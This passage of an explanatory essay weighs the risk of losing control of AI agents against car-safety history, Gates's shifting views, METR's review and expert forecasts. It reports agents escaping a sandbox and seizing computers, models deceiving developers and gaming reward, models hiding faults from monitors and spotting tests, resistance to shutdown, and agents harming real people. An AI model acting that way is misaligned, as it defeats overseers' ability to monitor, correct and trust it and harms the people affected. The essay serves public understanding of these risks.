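The facts also come mostly from the companies involved, whereas after a car crash the police and the coroner write their own accounts. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's report and promised to publish more about its side, but by late July it had added only a seven-point update to its blog post. According to Fortune (2026), security researchers and executives put significant pressure on OpenAI to share what it had learned. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation but said that no company would solve AI safety by "working in secret".

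Drivers also make their mistakes independently, whereas all copies of an AI model have the same weights and so the same tendencies. That may be why 17 of the 19 actions came from a single model.

The biggest difference is in what people learn from a failure. When carmakers strengthened a door, the next crash didn't move to a part of the car that nobody was inspecting. Punishing a model for visible misbehaviour can have that effect. Suppose developers have 200 trial versions of a model with a bad tendency, half of which show it in tests while the other half hide it. Training that punishes what testers see corrects 90 of the first hundred and none of the second:

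100 ÷ (10 + 100) ≈ 91%

Far fewer versions are now bad, but nine in ten of the bad ones have hidden faults, up from half. Bengio's panel reports a similar effect, finding that penalising models for evading oversight reduces the behaviour but can also produce outputs that get past the monitors. Developers can therefore learn a good deal from small failures about clumsy systems, but much less about systems that are good at concealment.

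### How low the risk is

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a review in October 2026 of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because safeguards or training had made them safe. METR called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. METR also saw examples, withheld from the public version, that suggested the monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

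Safety that depends on models being weak declines as they improve. In February, Bengio's panel judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control, partly because agents reliably failed on longer tasks. The length of task they could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By November, METR was reporting that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The panel may still have been right in February, but one of its reasons had weakened by November.

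A low risk also adds up if people keep taking it. With an invented figure of 1% for each new generation of models, and 30 generations:

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

Developers could do better than this if they became safer with each generation of models, and worse if the models' abilities grew faster than the developers' precautions. The car industry's record depends on safety improving with each generation, and METR's review gives little evidence of such improvement in AI.

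### Whether the long term distracts from the present

Gates left all this out in 2023 because he thought attention to long-term risks shouldn't come at the expense of immediate ones. TIME pointed out that the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell held the same view, and some critics suspected AI companies of talking about extinction to draw lawmakers' attention away from harms such as bias. Researchers can test whether attention to long-term risks reduces attention to immediate ones.

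Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, of the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from present harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people in total, they showed some participants headlines about AI as a threat to humanity and others headlines about its present harms or its benefits. They then asked how much various risks worried them. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more.

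Reading a headline or worrying about a risk takes little time, but a committee that spends a week on runaway AI can't spend that week on deepfakes. Laws passed since 2023 show little sign that one concern has displaced the other. The European AI Act has rules on AI in hiring, on labelling deepfakes and on the most powerful models. California passed its law on labelling AI images in 2024 and its law on catastrophic risks in 2025. Some measures address both kinds of risk. A duty to report incidents, for example, would cover those caused by a rogue agent and those caused by a criminal's agent.

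Gates's reason for putting off the risk also assumed that it would not arrive soon. He had allowed that artificial general intelligence could be a decade or a century away, but OpenAI's agents broke out three years later. They were nowhere near general intelligence in his sense, so some problems of control don't depend on reaching it. Bengio's panel thinks managing loss of control could require substantial preparation.

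### Gates's new view and the forecasts

In August 2026 Gates told GeekWire that he used to expect loss of control "many years from now" but was no longer convinced it was that far off. He had been listening to a podcast interview in which Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, said that developers understand less of what happens inside their systems as the systems become more capable. "What kind of risk have we chosen to run here?" Gates asked. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026) reports his complaint that the industry once treated AI escaping its creators' control as a milestone that would call for more caution, and then ignored it.

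Gates still ranks loss of control below misuse. The three main risks in his August essay were lost jobs, more capable criminals and harm to children's development. In September he said that the imminent danger from bad actors outweighs the longer-term danger of AI escaping human control, and that AI can't yet seize computers and resist being shut down. OpenAI's models had already seized some computers by then, but Hugging Face removed them, so his claim about resisting shutdown has held up better than his claim about seizing computers.

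By October he was explaining the problem much as safety researchers do. In an interview on the Decoder podcast, summarised by the Chinese site Huxiu, he said that reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error for a score, has a built-in defect. A model may exploit any rule its developers forgot to include in the score, and may deceive them or try to leave its sandbox to score higher. He regarded this as a failure of alignment and saw no sign of consciousness in it. He thought the most workable remedy was an outer layer of security that follows fixed rules. This is sensible, though the ExploitGym sandbox was also an outer layer.

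In his December letter, he goes further, telling Congress that researchers are improving the models' ability to improve themselves and that there is "no limit to how much better" AI can become. If he is right about both, Yudkowsky and Soares's reactor comparison becomes more serious.

Experts disagree enormously about how likely a disaster is. Forecasts from before the 2026 incidents include these:

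| Forecaster | What they were forecasting | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | Human extinction because of AI | below 0.01% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 (median) | Human extinction because of AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament (median) | Human extinction because of AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey (median) | AI causing extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% |
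| AI researchers, same survey (median) | The same outcome because people can't control AI | 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2024 | Human extinction because of AI within 30 years | 10–20% |
| Nate Soares, 2025 | Human extinction if development continues as now | at least 95% |

The two figures from the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues can't both be right. Failing to control AI is only one way for AI to cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophe from that cause can't be more likely than an AI catastrophe of any kind. Grace's team put the questions to different random groups, and the wording seems to have affected the answers about as much as the researchers' knowledge of the subject did.

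Superforecasters are people with an excellent record on questions about the next year or so, such as elections and wars. Like Gates, they tend to reason from the past, starting with how often similar things have happened before. This worked badly for predicting AI's progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, they gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. The AI experts were also wrong, but by less, at 8.6%. People who rely on the past were surprised by how fast AI moved, though neither mistake shows that the superforecasters are wrong about extinction.

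The institute later brought together 11 people who worried about AI and 11 who didn't, and had them debate for weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, the other group's was 0.12%, and the discussion hardly changed either. The short-term question that best divided the two groups was whether independent evaluators would find, before 2030, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Events in the summer of 2026 made this question much less hypothetical, but didn't settle it.

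### The four questions

Harm from uncontrolled AI agents has appeared early, and the British investigators could count the harmful actions individually. But they could count only the actions they detected, and the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. A gradual loss of control might involve no distinct incident, only a slow decline in the number of decisions that people could take back.

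People have survived and corrected every failure so far. A gradual loss of control would probably stay correctable for a long time, though correcting it would get harder. For a sudden loss, the incidents so far don't show how close a failure that Hugging Face could end in two days is to one that nobody could end.

AI rules have come sooner than car rules did, since developers in Europe and California already have to report serious incidents. But the rules may apply too late in a model's life. The voluntary tests in Trump's June order take place shortly before a model's release, so they do nothing about a model that escapes during development.

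Gates didn't mention one precedent from cars that is relevant to adaptation. From 2009 Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas Bengio's panel found that AI models now regularly identify test questions as tests without anyone having designed them to. Researchers at West Virginia University caught Volkswagen by measuring the cars' emissions on the road, where the software couldn't detect that they were being tested. AI evaluators need similarly realistic tests, but when the British institute gave its agents access to the real internet, some of them used it against real people.
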